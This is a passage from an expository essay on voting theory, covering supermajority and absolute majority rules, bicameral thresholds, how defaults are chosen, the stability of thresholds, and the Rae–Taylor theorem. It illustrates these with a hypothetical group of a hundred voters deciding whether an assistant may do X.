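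### Symmetric supermajority rules

The symmetric rule with parameter m, where m is greater than 0, has two cut-offs at equal distances from an even split:

- f = 1 if the margin is at least m
- f = −1 if the margin is −m or less
- f = 0 (a tie) if the margin lies between −m and m

These rules are Grossi's quotas above one half in different notation. With a hundred voters, for example, a quota of 67 becomes m = 34. Goodin and List prove the same result, that these are exactly the rules that satisfy May's conditions when monotonicity replaces positive responsiveness.

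Their proof first describes a larger family of rules. When everybody votes, an anonymous and monotonic rule can depend only on X's margin, and a higher margin can never give X a worse result. The rule therefore has two cut-offs on the scale from −n to n. X loses at or below the lower one, wins at or above the upper one, and ties in between. Neutrality requires the cut-offs to be equally far from zero on opposite sides, which gives the symmetric rules. If the designer instead puts the cut-offs next to each other, ties are impossible and the result is a supermajority rule.

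With a hundred voters, there are 5,253 rules with two cut-offs. Of these, 102 never give a tie and 51 are neutral, but no rule does both. Simple majority comes closest because it ties only at 50 to 50, while every other neutral rule also ties at other splits.

The drawback of the symmetric rule is that many votes may have to change to break a tie. Goodin and List call a rule positively k-responsive if, from any tie, k votes moving towards an option are always enough to make it win. May's condition is the case k = 1. Under the symmetric two-thirds rule for a hundred voters, k is 33, because X can tie with only 34 votes and then needs 33 more voters to switch to reach 67. If any k₁ of n voters can block a result, then k must be greater than n − 2k₁, so a smaller veto group always means a less responsive rule. The symmetric two-thirds rule is the only anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule for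 a hundred voters in which any 34 can block either result and 33 changed votes always break a tie.

Many criminal juries are closer to the symmetric kind of supermajority rule, although juries are usually given as the example of a rule with a protected default. An English jury may return a verdict of ten to two, and it needs that majority to acquit as well as to convict. With seven votes for conviction and five against, it is hung, and the prosecution may seek a retrial. In the formula, n is 12 and m is 8, and any three jurors can block either verdict, so the count of votes is neutral. The presumption of innocence lies instead in the standard of proof that each juror applies and in what happens to a defendant after a hung jury.

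The word "supermajority" can cause confusion, since some economists use it for symmetric rules. Whether a two-thirds rule is neutral depends on what happens when neither option gets two thirds. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, correctly list two-thirds majority as neutral because, under their definition, both options win in that case. The rule does not satisfy their decisiveness condition, which requires a unique winner. They find neutrality "hard to quarrel with" in political elections, but accept that it may be the wrong requirement for constitutional amendments, where a society may want to favour leaving the text alone.

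### Thresholds inside ordinary majorities

Many rules called majority rule also favour one option. The smallest bias comes from the convention that a motion fails on a tie. With a hundred voters, this is the supermajority rule with m = 2, in the first row of the table of blocking sizes, and it has the same effect as adding one vote against the motion.

The rule that a tied vote defeats a motion matters less as the group grows. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, the probability of a tie is 50% with two voters, 37.5% with four and about 8% with a hundred. In a committee of two, the rule means that both members must support a motion for it to pass. It has no effect when the number of voters is odd and all of them vote.

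Favouring one option can still decide a result in a large body. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule gives an example in *Absolute Voting Rules* (2005). A chamber of 100 members passes a law by 26 votes to 25 while 49 members are away. All 49 would have voted against it, so with full attendance it would have failed by 74 to 26. When everyone is back, the opponents move to repeal it, but 24 of the 49 vote against repeal because they dislike changing the law again so soon. The vote is tied at 50 to 50, and the law stays. Both votes use simple majority, under which a tied motion fails.

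A rule can favour one option more strongly when its threshold is counted on all members, which Vermeule calls an absolute voting rule, than when it is counted on the votes cast, a simple voting rule. Suppose that 40 of a hundred members vote for a measure, 20 vote against it, and 40 abstain or stay away. The measure has two thirds of the votes cast, but it doesn't have a majority of the members, which would take 51 votes. Under the absolute rule, the 40 members who did not vote have the same effect as 40 no votes.

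An absolute majority rule thus requires a larger share of the votes cast as participation falls. In a body of 100 members, 51 votes are 51% of the votes cast when everyone votes, 68% when 75 members vote and 85% when 60 do. If only 51 members vote, X needs all of their votes to win. The rule also breaks neutrality in May's framework, which includes abstentions. With 40 votes for X, 20 against and 40 abstentions, X loses, and it still loses if everyone who voted reverses their vote.

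Vermeule collects cases in which the choice of base decided, or could have decided, the result. When the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution came before the Senate, 22 of the 34 senators voted for it, ten voted against and two did not record a vote. Twenty-two is more than two thirds of the votes cast but less than two thirds of the members. The amendment went to the states, which ratified it. In *Lewis v. University of Pittsburgh*, five of the eight judges available voted for a rehearing by the full court, but the court's rule required a majority of all ten judges, so there was no rehearing. In India, most constitutional amendments need both a majority of each house's total membership and two thirds of those present and voting. The majority of total membership is harder to reach whenever fewer than three quarters of the members vote.

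An absolute rule also leaves voters no way to stay neutral. *Majorities with a quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010) compares rules for voters who can vote yes, vote no, attend but abstain, or stay at home. In the Swedish parliament, which compares only yes and no votes, a member who doesn't want to favour either side can abstain or stay at home. In the Finnish parliament, which requires a majority of those present, abstaining has the effect of a no vote, so a neutral member has to stay at home. Under an absolute majority, which the French National Assembly and the Spanish Congress use for certain kinds of legislation, every choice but a yes vote counts against the proposal. The question doesn't arise in the Norwegian parliament, where members are expected to be present and must vote yes or no.

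Vermeule nevertheless defends absolute rules. Under a simple rule, the 26 members who passed their law in a half-empty chamber overruled 74 colleagues, which a requirement of 51 votes would have prevented. Vermeule compares the absolute rule to insurance, because it lets a majority's members be absent without fear of a surprise vote but makes it harder for the majority to pass its own measures. For example, a measure with 50 votes for it and 20 against fails. Requiring two-thirds of the votes cast protects less well against surprise votes. In an evenly divided chamber, 50 supporters can still win by 50 to 25 if 25 opponents are away.

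This is a good argument when one side has more absences than the other, and it shows that favouring the default can serve the majority. It is weaker when the people who don't vote don't mind either way, because the rule then counts their indifference as opposition. Vermeule also reports that Keith Dougherty and Julian Edward compared the two kinds of majority on a range of welfare criteria in a 2005 manuscript and preferred simple majority on most of them. Their comparison left out strategic voting and the difficulty of getting a majority to attend, and much of Vermeule's case depends on these.

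A presiding officer may be tempted to exploit the difference between simple and absolute majority rules. In 2004 a resolution in the Philippine Senate received nine votes in favour, none against and nine abstentions. The minority that had proposed it declared victory, but the Senate President ruled that nine ayes and nine abstentions made a tie, so the resolution had failed. In Vermeule's reading, the ruling turned a simple majority rule into an absolute one to protect the larger bloc.

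### Two chambers that must agree

A legislature can use simple majority in every vote and still require much more than a majority overall. Suppose the hundred voters sit in two chambers of 50, and the assistant may do X only if each chamber approves it by simple majority. If 60 voters favour X, 30 in each chamber, X passes 30 to 20 in both. If 35 of them sit in the first chamber and 25 in the second, X fails because the second chamber ties 25 to 25. X can fail even with 75 supporters, if all 25 opponents sit in the same chamber. It can pass with as few as 52 supporters, if 26 sit in each chamber, but it is certain to pass only with at least 76.

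The political scientist Adam Przeworski gives a formula for the hidden threshold in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations* (2009). Let p* be the lower chamber's share of all the seats, and p the share of the motion's supporters who sit there. If p is greater than p*, supporters are overrepresented in the lower chamber and the motion is in danger in the upper one. To pass there, it needs a share of all the members greater than

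½ × (1 − p*) / (1 − p).

If a motion's supporters are spread across the two chambers in proportion to the seats, the threshold is half of all the members. If the chambers are equal in size but 60% of the supporters sit in the lower one, the motion needs 62.5% of all the members. If 62.5% of the supporters sit there, it needs two thirds. In the US Congress, the House has 81% of the seats, and the threshold reaches two thirds when only about 86% of the supporters are in the House. Small differences in how two chambers are elected can raise the threshold this much.

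The formula uses average shares, so it probably understates the obstacle for narrow majorities. If 52 supporters are assigned to seats at random, the chance that they split 26–26 is only about one in six. A bare majority will therefore usually fail, even though the threshold is one half on average.

A two-chamber system is not strictly a supermajority rule, because the result depends on where the supporters sit as well as on how many there are. It therefore violates anonymity as well as neutrality. When the chambers are the same size, members can still exchange roles by switching chambers, so the rule is equitable in the sense of Bartholdi and colleagues, as the county system was. When the sizes differ, as in the United States, a member of the smaller chamber has a role that no member of the larger one can take. Neutrality fails in both cases because a disagreement between the chambers always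 defeats the motion, whichever side has more votes in total. A neutral version would treat the disagreement as a tie.

To estimate the actual threshold in the United States, Przeworski cites a model by Matias Iaryczower, Gabriel Katz and Sebastian Saiegh in which senators treat the size of the House majority as a sign of a bill's quality. In that model, a House bill needs a four-fifths majority in the House to pass the Senate, which Przeworski converts to about 74% of all members of Congress. The figure depends on the model, but it is higher than the two thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

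Such arrangements are common. Among 13,078 annual observations of national legislatures since 1788, Przeworski counts 6,019 with two chambers, and in 4,653 of these both chambers had to agree for a bill to become law. A president, a monarch or someone else outside the legislature could often block a bill too. At the end of the twentieth century, about 80% of representative systems had a divided legislature or an outside veto of this kind, not counting the courts.

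James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended second chambers without relying on a preference for existing law. Where each district elects one member by plurality, a quarter of the voters (half the voters in half the districts) can be enough to elect a majority of the legislature. A second chamber then protects against rule by a minority. Przeworski replies that a proportional electoral system would solve that problem more directly. His reply is convincing about the choice of remedy, but a country that keeps its plurality elections still has the problem.

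Przeworski mainly objects that two chambers protect existing law on every subject, whatever its content. He would prefer explicit rules about which issues need more than a simple majority. A two-thirds clause for constitutional amendments at least specifies the decisions it covers, whereas a second chamber raises the threshold for passing a new tax, repealing an old one or correcting a badly drafted statute.

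## How the default is chosen and how long it lasts

An explicit two-thirds clause names the decisions it covers, but the 67-vote threshold does not determine which option needs 67 votes. Suppose again that 60 of the hundred voters favour X and 40 oppose it. If the organiser asks "Shall we allow X?", the motion gets 60 votes and fails, so the assistant may not do X. If the organiser asks "Shall we forbid X?", the motion gets 40 votes and fails, so the assistant may do X.

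### Two wordings of one question

With a threshold of 67, the wording decides the result whenever X has between 34 and 66 supporters. From 67 upwards both questions lead to permission, and from 33 downwards both lead to a ban. A higher threshold widens the band:

| Votes a motion needs | Levels of support for X at which the wording decides | How many levels |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 1 |
| 60 | 41 to 59 | 19 |
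| 67 | 34 to 66 | 33 |
| 75 | 26 to 74 | 49 |
| 100 | 1 to 99 | 99 |

Rewording the question as a ban on X reverses every vote and also reverses what a successful motion means. In May's notation, the reworded rule is −f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ). A rule is neutral exactly when this equals f(D₁, …, Dₙ), meaning that the wording makes no difference. Rewording changes the required margin from m to 2 − m, for instance from 34 to −32. The margin stays the same only if m is 1, the neutral case.

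When each voter had a 60% chance of favouring X, the two-thirds rule allowed X only about 9% of the time. If the question is instead "Shall we forbid X?", the same voters almost always allow it. This assumes that people answer the two questions consistently. Survey researchers have found since the 1940s that some people who would not "allow" something would also not "forbid" it, so with real voters the wording can matter even under simple majority.

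In *Counting the Many*, a critical history of supermajority rules, Schwartzberg describes a referendum whose outcome depended on the choice of default. In 2005 British Columbia voted on a new electoral system designed by 160 citizens, a nearly random sample. The new system won 57.7% of the vote and majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, but the provincial government had required 60% of the vote, so the old system stayed with 42.3% support. If the government had instead required 60% to keep the old system, the old system would have lost by a wide margin.

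### What makes an option the default

People usually defend a default on one of four grounds: it is the status quo, it amounts to doing nothing, it respects an existing right, or it risks the less harmful mistake. These grounds can favor different defaults for the same decision.

The most common default is the status quo, but Przeworski remarks that its link with supermajority rules is "not a logical one". A legislature could decide, for example, that a bill extending intellectual property rights passes unless two thirds of the members object, which would make the change the default. Przeworski wrote in 2009 that he knew of no such rule, but the European Union adopted one in 2011. When the European Commission recommends a fine for a euro country that breaks the budget rules, the fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments votes against it.

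There may also be no single status quo to protect. Goodin and List point to the European Union, where existing policy often differs between member states, so a common default would arbitrarily favour some states' policies. An assistant that gives medical advice in five countries and refuses to in five others would raise the same problem. Even where there is one status quo, it may be recent. In May 2008 the Supreme Court of California ruled that the state constitution permitted same-sex marriage, and that November 52.3% of voters amended the constitution to end it. A two-thirds requirement for amendments would have preserved a right less than six months old. A year earlier, the same requirement would have made it harder for supporters of same-sex marriage to write that right into the constitution.

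Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that doing nothing is not a neutral choice, because some policy is in force whatever a government does or fails to do. If people disagree about that policy, some of them live under one they oppose. He quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who wrote that "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action". Rae concludes that government by universal consent is logically impossible. If both changing a policy and keeping it required unanimity, one dissenter on each side would leave a group in which "we both refused to change policy and refused to keep it the same". One of the two has to go ahead without everyone's consent. The same holds whenever a symmetric supermajority rule gives a tie.

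What counts as doing nothing also depends on when the decision is made. Rae cites Alexander Hamilton's argument in *Federalist* 22 against requiring more than a majority for national decisions. Hamilton imagined a country that needs peace while its wartime ally wants to keep fighting. The ally would only have to bribe enough people to block the peace. A high threshold for action therefore helps preserve peace before a war but makes the war harder to end once it has begun. In the running example, "doing nothing" has two possible meanings from the start. If the assistant already does X, it could mean that the voters leave the permission in place or that the assistant refuses requests for X.

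An existing right gives a more definite default, provided that people agree on who has it. Goodin and List mention the libertarian view that people should keep their money unless there is a strong case for taking it. This view would support the rule in nearly a third of American states that a tax increase needs the votes of three fifths or more of the legislature. Rae objects that the strict version, under which nobody loses anything without consenting, would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat when the money could feed someone else's sick child. Schwartzberg adds that a minority veto can stop the extension of rights as easily as their removal, and cites the use of the filibuster against civil rights laws. Both objections apply when one person's right is another's loss. A right to medical information and a right to protection from bad advice would give opposite defaults for X.

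A default chosen to avoid the more harmful error doesn't depend on history, so it is available even when there is no status quo. A criminal court presumes innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and it would do so even for a crime nobody had ever been tried for. The argument supports no default when neither error is much worse than the other. Goodin and List give the example of a drug that at worst has mildly unpleasant side effects and at best relieves a mildly unpleasant condition. They suggest that the state license the drug if it is 90% certain that it works, ban it if it is 90% certain that it does more harm than good, and otherwise let shops sell it without official approval.

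This is the most defensible of the four grounds, but people often disagree about X because they disagree about which mistake is worse. The hundred voters also cannot settle the default by a simple-majority vote once they know what they think of X. The 60 supporters would make permission the default, and permission would then need only 34 votes. Whichever side is larger would choose its own option as the default and win, so the two votes together would amount to simple majority rule. A default can change the result only if someone other than the current majority chooses it, or if the voters choose it before they know which side they will be on.

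### How long a default lasts

Suppose the hundred vote every year, and changing the current policy always takes 67 votes. X starts out forbidden and has 60 supporters, so it stays forbidden. In the second year support rises to 67, and the group allows X. Two years later support has fallen to 40, but X stays allowed because repeal needs 67 votes and has only 60. The table compares this rule with three others: requiring 67 votes for X every year, letting a permission lapse after two years unless 67 vote to renew it, and simple majority.

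| Year | Supporters of X | Default follows the status quo | Default is always the ban | Permission lapses after two years | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| 2 | 67 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 3 | 60 | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| 4 | 40 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 5 | 33 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
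| 6 | 60 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

An example is a 100-member body that needs 67 votes to change the default and adopts X in the second year. If the default follows the status quo, 60 supporters are too few to adopt X in the first year but more than enough to keep it in the third. With 34 to 66 supporters, the result depends on which side last reached 67 votes. Adopting X also moves the minority veto from its opponents, any 34 of whom could keep X out, to its supporters, any 34 of whom can now keep it in.

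This arrangement is not a decision rule in May's sense, because the result depends on the current policy as well as the votes. At any single vote it is an ordinary supermajority rule, with m = 34 while X is forbidden and m = −32 while X is allowed. Over time it is symmetric, since reversing all the votes and the starting policy reverses every later result. It therefore favours whichever policy came first, whether that is X or its absence. Someone could defend it as neutral in this wider sense, but it still keeps X in force in the fourth year despite 60 opponents.

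The advantage can last a very long time. If everyone voted by tossing a coin, opponents would reach 67 in only about one vote in 2,300, so with one vote a year a policy would last about 2,300 years on average. If each voter had a 60% chance of favouring X, the group would typically take about eleven years to allow it, and the chance of repeal in any later year would be less than one in ten million. Real opinions change together, after a scandal for instance, so repeal is much more likely than in these calculations. The timing of a vote also matters more, because supporters need to reach 67 only once and will want a vote when feeling is strongest.

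A fixed default avoids this dependence on history. Rae finds one in the work of Knut Wicksell, a Swedish economist who proposed in 1896 that public spending should need the unanimous or nearly unanimous consent of parliament. As Rae reads him, unanimity would be necessary to continue spending as well as to increase it, so the default is always no spending. Rae interprets John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician who opposed federal tariffs, similarly. Calhoun wanted each major interest to have a veto, and Rae argues that the veto had to cover existing laws as well as new ones, because South Carolina wanted to end a tariff that was already harming it.

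With a fixed default, any blocking minority can end an arrangement that everybody else has come to rely on. If hospitals have built their services around the assistant's advice, 34 voters can take it away in any year. Supporters of supermajority rules appeal to this kind of reliance when they defend the status quo as the default, since people plan and invest on the assumption that the law will stay as it is. Schwartzberg answers that a threshold is too blunt to protect only the right institutions. The reliance argument justifies protecting a permission that hospitals have used for years, but not a ban on which nobody has built anything or a permission that is a week old.

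An expiry date is a compromise that protects the permission from a passing change of opinion for two years, after which its supporters have to find 67 votes again. The length of the term determines how long a decision can stay in force after losing its support. The renewal threshold is a separate choice, and a group could reasonably require 67 votes to begin something and only 51 to continue it.

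A deadline can also limit the time for gathering votes. An amendment to the US Constitution needs ratification by three quarters of the states, now 38. Congress set a time limit for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex, and later extended it to June 1982. By then 35 states had ratified it. According to Schwartzberg, seven more votes in the senates of Nevada, North Carolina and Florida would have been enough. A deadline can therefore defeat a proposal even if its opponents never won more than a few close votes. The amendment on congressional pay that James Madison proposed in 1789 had no time limit, and the thirty-eighth state ratified it in 1992. Its supporters could add together majorities from different centuries, although 38 states may never have favoured it at the same time.

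### Votes on the threshold itself

How long a threshold lasts depends on the rule for changing it. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement by simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55% that year. It passed with 53.4% of the vote, which was too little to approve a bond under either threshold.

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which voting thresholds would survive if the group could vote on them. In their model, a group chooses between the status quo and a change, which needs s votes to pass. A threshold s is self-stable if no other threshold is strictly preferred by s or more members. Indifferent members therefore count as votes for keeping the current rule.

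A vote on the threshold makes a difference only if the members hold it before they know their views on particular changes. If 60 of the hundred already want X and the threshold is 67, those 60 would like to lower it to 60, but they need 67 votes for that too. So Barberà and Jackson assume that each member knows only the probability that he or she will favour a future change. Members vote independently, and each receives 1 if the decision goes their way and 0 otherwise.

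If all members have the same probability of wanting a change, simple majority is the only self-stable threshold, leaving aside who wins an even split. The reason is the same as for self-maintaining rules. If 60 of the hundred members wanted some change, any given member would have a 60% chance of being among them, however rarely the group wants changes.

The result that simple majority is the only stable threshold depends on the members being alike, a condition that summaries of *Choosing How to Choose* sometimes omit. Barberà and Jackson give an example of ten members: four are cautious and favour a change with probability 1%, and six are reformers and favour it with probability 99%. If exactly seven members support a change, they are almost certainly the six reformers and one cautious member. Each cautious member then has only about a one-in-four chance of being among the supporters, and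 so would rather the change failed. With eight supporters the chance is slightly more than a half, so cautious members prefer a threshold of eight. By the same reasoning, reformers prefer four.

Simple majority, which here is six votes, does not last, because the six reformers can lower the threshold to four. The four cautious members then have enough votes to raise it to eight, and the reformers have too few to lower it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable. They last even though most members want a lower one, because that majority has only six votes. A supermajority rule's survival is therefore poor evidence that people approve of it.

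Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In another example, three of five members each have a probability of 1/2 of favouring a change, and the other two have probabilities of 3/8 and 3/16. The first three members lower a threshold of three to two, then the other two raise it back to three, and so on. Barberà and Jackson show that this cannot happen if the group rules out thresholds below a simple majority.

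Most constitutions avoid the problem by making the rules harder to change than ordinary laws. Simple majority for ordinary decisions is always stable if changing it requires unanimity. Simple majority gives the members the highest total chance of getting their way, so any other threshold either leaves at least one member worse off, who can then block the change, or makes no difference to anyone. Requiring two thirds for a change of rules is not always enough. In a group of five cautious members and eleven reformers, a simple majority is nine votes of sixteen. All eleven reformers would like to lower that threshold, and they have the votes to do so because they make up just over two thirds of the group.

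These results assume that missing a wanted change is as bad as suffering an unwanted one. Barberà and Jackson find that thresholds behave in much the same way if members who favour change more often also care more about it, but not for arbitrary differences in how much members care. They also assume that votes are independent, and they consider only threshold rules, which all treat members alike.

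In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Yotam Gafni drops this last restriction and lets the rules favour particular people as well as particular options. He is interested in organisations that run on blockchain contracts, where the members can often vote to change the voting system itself. His conclusions are much bleaker than those for the anonymous rules discussed earlier. Suppose the hundred members use simple majority, and everyone expects future votes to be like coin tosses. Each member then gets their way about 54.0% of the time. If 51 of them restricted voting to themselves, those 51 would get their way about 55.6% of the time, and they have enough votes to make the change.

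Whether a rule is stable also depends on how indifferent voters vote. Gafni considers one test in which they vote to keep the current rule, and a stricter one in which they may vote either way and a rule is stable only if it survives whatever they do. Under the stricter test, if voters expect each vote to be a coin toss, dictatorship is the only stable rule among the monotonic rules that follow unanimous votes. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo use simple majority, so each expects to get their way three times out of four. Someone proposes passing any motion that Ann or Ben supports. Ann would gain when she alone supports a motion and lose when Ben alone does. These cases are equally likely, so she is indifferent, as is Ben. If they both vote yes, the proposal passes against Cleo's objection. Ann can then pass any motion alone, including one that makes her dictator.

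The stricter test is better for studying what could happen over a very long time than for predicting what is likely to happen soon, because Ann and Ben have no reason to take the first step. Gafni finds that if indifferent voters keep the current rule, and a rule must be stable whatever the members jointly expect, only three kinds of weighted voting last: dictatorship, simple majority among three particular members, and a system in which one member has a veto but needs the agreement of one of certain others. If a rule only has to be stable under at least one shared expectation, every weighted voting rule passes.

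A separate rule for amendments helps here too. If changing the voting rule requires unanimity, simple majority is stable in a group with an odd number of members, whatever the members jointly expect. High thresholds are less secure, even when changing them requires unanimity. Suppose the hundred members form blocs of 33, 33 and 34, and expect two blocs to support every future proposal and the third to oppose it, with each pair equally likely. Under a threshold of 68 or more, every proposal fails, and each member gets their way one time in three. Under a threshold of 66, every proposal passes, and each member gets their way two times in three. All hundred would vote for the lower threshold, even though each expects to be in the losing bloc sometimes.

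Gafni sees this preference for action over deadlock in two historical cases. The Treaty of Lisbon, which moved many areas of European Union policy from unanimity to qualified majority voting, fits well because every member state had to agree to give up its veto. The replacement of the Articles of Confederation by the US Constitution is a weaker example because the framers bypassed the old amendment rule. The Articles could be amended only with the consent of all thirteen states, but the framers provided that the Constitution would take effect once nine had ratified it.

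Members who think ahead may also leave a rule alone because they fear that changing it would lead to a further change they dislike. In the group of four cautious members and six reformers, far-sighted reformers would not lower the threshold to four, knowing that the cautious members would then raise it to eight. Gafni used a computer to test such foresight for weighted voting in groups of up to five members, again with coin-toss expectations. Foresight made additional rules stable in groups of four and five. With five members, these additional rules gave the group a higher total chance of getting its way than the rules that were stable without foresight.

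All of this assumes that people follow the amendment rule. Gafni doubts that a stricter rule for amendments protects much in practice, because whoever controls ordinary decisions also controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the stricter rule ineffective. In the US Senate, for example, ending debate on a change to the rules takes two thirds of the senators voting. In 2013 a majority avoided this requirement by voting 52 to 48 to overrule the presiding officer's reading of the existing rules, and from then on a simple majority could end debate on most presidential nominations.

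## Does treating voters equally require treating options equally?

Critics of supermajority requirements such as the Senate's often object that they treat citizens unequally, which is a graver charge than that they slow legislation down. May's theorem seems to back the charge with a proof. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The members of a group are political equals, so their decision rule should treat them equally.
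2. A rule treats voters equally only if it is anonymous.
3. A rule treats voters equally only if it is neutral.
4. The rule should also give one result for every profile and be positively responsive.
5. Simple majority is the only rule that meets all these conditions (May's theorem).
6. Therefore the group should use simple majority.

The conclusion follows if the first four steps are true. But Saunders (2010) points out in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* that a formal result can only be one part of an argument for majority rule. Each condition needs its own defence. May himself thought that a group might prefer to violate neutrality to entrench constitutional rights.

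Step 4 has little to do with equality, since a rule that declares every vote a tie treats all voters alike. The ordinary two-thirds rule breaks only one of May's conditions, neutrality, so the case against it rests on step 3. That is the weak step, because neutrality concerns options, while anonymity concerns people. To conclude that a rule favours the people who want a ban because it favours the ban, we need a further premise linking options to people.

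### Options have supporters

Rae (1975) links the unequal treatment of options to the unequal treatment of voters, and the political scientist Anthony McGann adopts his argument. The status quo, like any default, suits some people better than others, so a rule that protects it favors those people.

*Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* quantifies the default's advantage under a supermajority rule in large elections where voting is voluntary and takes some effort. In these elections, simple majority selects the option with the greater total benefit. The two-thirds rule selects the option with the greater total when benefits to the default's supporters are counted four times. This extra weight goes to whoever supports the default in a particular vote, so it makes some people more powerful than others only if the same people keep supporting the default.

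Suppose the hundred voters decide on fifty permissions, with a ban as the default each time. Forty cautious members vote against every permission, and the other sixty vote for every one. Because sixty votes fall short of two-thirds, the cautious members win all fifty decisions. If the group instead gave each cautious member two votes and used simple majority, the ban would win every time by 80 to 60, with the same results. That second rule clearly treats voters unequally. The two-thirds rule is still anonymous, because swapping ballots between members would not change any result, but this does not help the sixty people who never win. In this case, treating the options unequally also leads to treating the voters unequally.

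Now suppose that each member is as likely to favour a permission as to oppose it, independently of the other members and of their own views on other issues. Each member then supports the default about half the time, so all benefit equally often from the rule's bias towards it. The two-thirds rule favours the ban as strongly as before, but it favours no member over another. The members have a different complaint, which is that they all do worse under this rule, each getting their way about 50% of the time, compared with 54% under simple majority.

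Most groups lie between these extremes. The table also includes a group in which half the members favour a typical permission with 30% probability and the other half with 70% probability. Simple majority here uses a coin toss to break ties.

| How the members vote | Two-thirds rule, ban as default | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| 40 always oppose, 60 always favour | cautious 100%, others 0% | cautious 0%, others 100% |
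| 50 favour with probability 30%, 50 with 70% | cautious 70%, others 30% | 54% each |
| all favour with probability 50% | 50% each | 54% each |

*How often members get their way.*

In the mixed group, the rule gives the cautious half a large and lasting advantage, although no member votes the same way every time. Step 3 is therefore true of some groups and false of others. Non-neutrality makes a rule treat people unequally to the extent that their support for the default depends on lasting differences between them.

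Some philosophers would say that the members are still equal despite the cautious members' fifty victories. *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"* (Su 2019) describes a view on which voters are equal if each has the same chance of casting the decisive vote, before anyone knows how the votes will fall. The two-thirds rule meets this standard. If the hundred vote by tossing coins, each has the same chance of being decisive, about one in 3,200, compared with about 8% under simple majority. Su also notes that the philosopher Niko Kolodny is among those who find supermajority voting compatible with political equality.

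An equal chance of being decisive is too weak a standard for a group whose divisions everyone knows in advance. The sixty permissive members have that chance only in an imaginary election where nobody has settled opinions. But anyone who rejects the standard on their behalf must also reject it on behalf of minorities under simple majority rule.

### The Rae–Taylor theorem

Simple majority's advantage in the group without lasting divisions is an instance of a general theorem. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked which threshold a committee member should want before knowing what the committee will vote on. He imagined a typical member, Ego, who is disappointed when the committee rejects a proposal Ego supports or adopts one Ego opposes.

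Rae assumed that both disappointments are equally bad, and equally bad on every issue. He also assumed that members vote independently and are each as likely to vote yes as no, so the 32 ways a committee of five can vote are equally likely. If a proposal needs four votes, it fails despite Ego's support when at most two of the other four members back it, which can happen in 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 ways. It passes despite Ego's opposition only when all four others vote for it, which can happen in one way.

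| Votes needed | Ego's proposal fails | Proposal passes against Ego | Ego gets their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 17 of 32 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 20 of 32 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 22 of 32 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 20 of 32 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 17 of 32 |

*Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proves that, for committees of every size, simple majority minimises the probability that a typical member will be on the losing side, if members vote independently and do not know their future preferences. In a committee with an even number of members, requiring half the votes does as well as requiring one more than half, because the two rules differ only in who wins a tie.

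The Rae–Taylor theorem is a better argument for simple majority than the appeal to equality, because it gives every member a reason of their own to want the rule. It also doesn't assume neutrality, so it needs no argument that treating voters equally requires treating options equally. A threshold that favours one option does worse because members get the outcome they opposed more often.

The argument for simple majority does not require members to be equally likely to vote either way. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, review later work in which members differ in how likely they are to support the status quo. As long as everyone always cares equally about the outcome, simple majority still produces the greatest total satisfaction, even if votes are correlated, because it always satisfies the larger side.

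The assumption of equal stakes matters much more. Rae set aside what he called positional preferences, such as a conservative's view that an unwanted change is worse than an unwanted delay. If the unwanted change is twice as bad, a committee of five does better with a threshold of four votes than three. Schmitz and Tröger note that any threshold can be best, given suitable preferences of this kind.

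Stakes can also be unequal because minorities care more than majorities. Suppose three people vote, and whenever they split two to one, the dissenter cares three times as much as each of the others. Simple majority rule then does more harm than good in every split. Schmitz and Tröger prove that in such a group, a neutral rule that tosses a coin unless the majority is large enough can be better for everyone. Strong feeling in minorities is therefore a reason for caution about narrow majorities, but only a difference between the options themselves can justify a default.

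### What factions change

The theorem guarantees each member the best chance of getting their way only if members have similar prospects, and factions make those prospects unequal. In Rae's committee of five, independent voters each get their way 11 times in 16. If three of them agree to settle each question among themselves by majority and then vote as a bloc, each of the three gets their way 12 times in 16. The other two get their way only 8 times in 16, no better than if they had not voted.

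When factions are permanent, a minority can lose every vote. Saunders imagines a society of eight people in which the same five always outvote the same three. Over eight decisions, simple majority gives the five their way every time and the three nothing, which satisfies 40 individual wishes in total. If each group won in proportion to its size, the five would get their way five times and the three would get theirs three times. The total would fall to 34, but everyone would have some share in governing. Saunders thinks the three can reasonably reject simple majority as rigged against them.

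He suggests lottery voting as an alternative for such societies. Everybody votes, and one ballot drawn at random decides. Each voter has the same chance of deciding, and the smaller group wins about three decisions in eight. May's theorem excludes this procedure only because May's definition of a rule requires the same votes always to give the same result, not because the procedure violates equality. So democracy and political equality together do not entail majority rule. This is Saunders's main thesis, though he prefers majority rule wherever minorities shift from issue to issue.

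A supermajority rule would not help the three in the way its defenders usually promise. Suppose that a motion needs six of the eight votes. Neither group can pass anything alone, so the default stands in all eight decisions. If the default is always what the three want, they win everything and the five always lose. If it always suits the five, the three are no better off than before. If it suits each group half the time, everyone gets their way four times and the total is 32, less than under proportional shares. Rae similarly concluded in 1969 that the danger of exploitation by a faction is not limited to majority rule.

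### The case against supermajority rules

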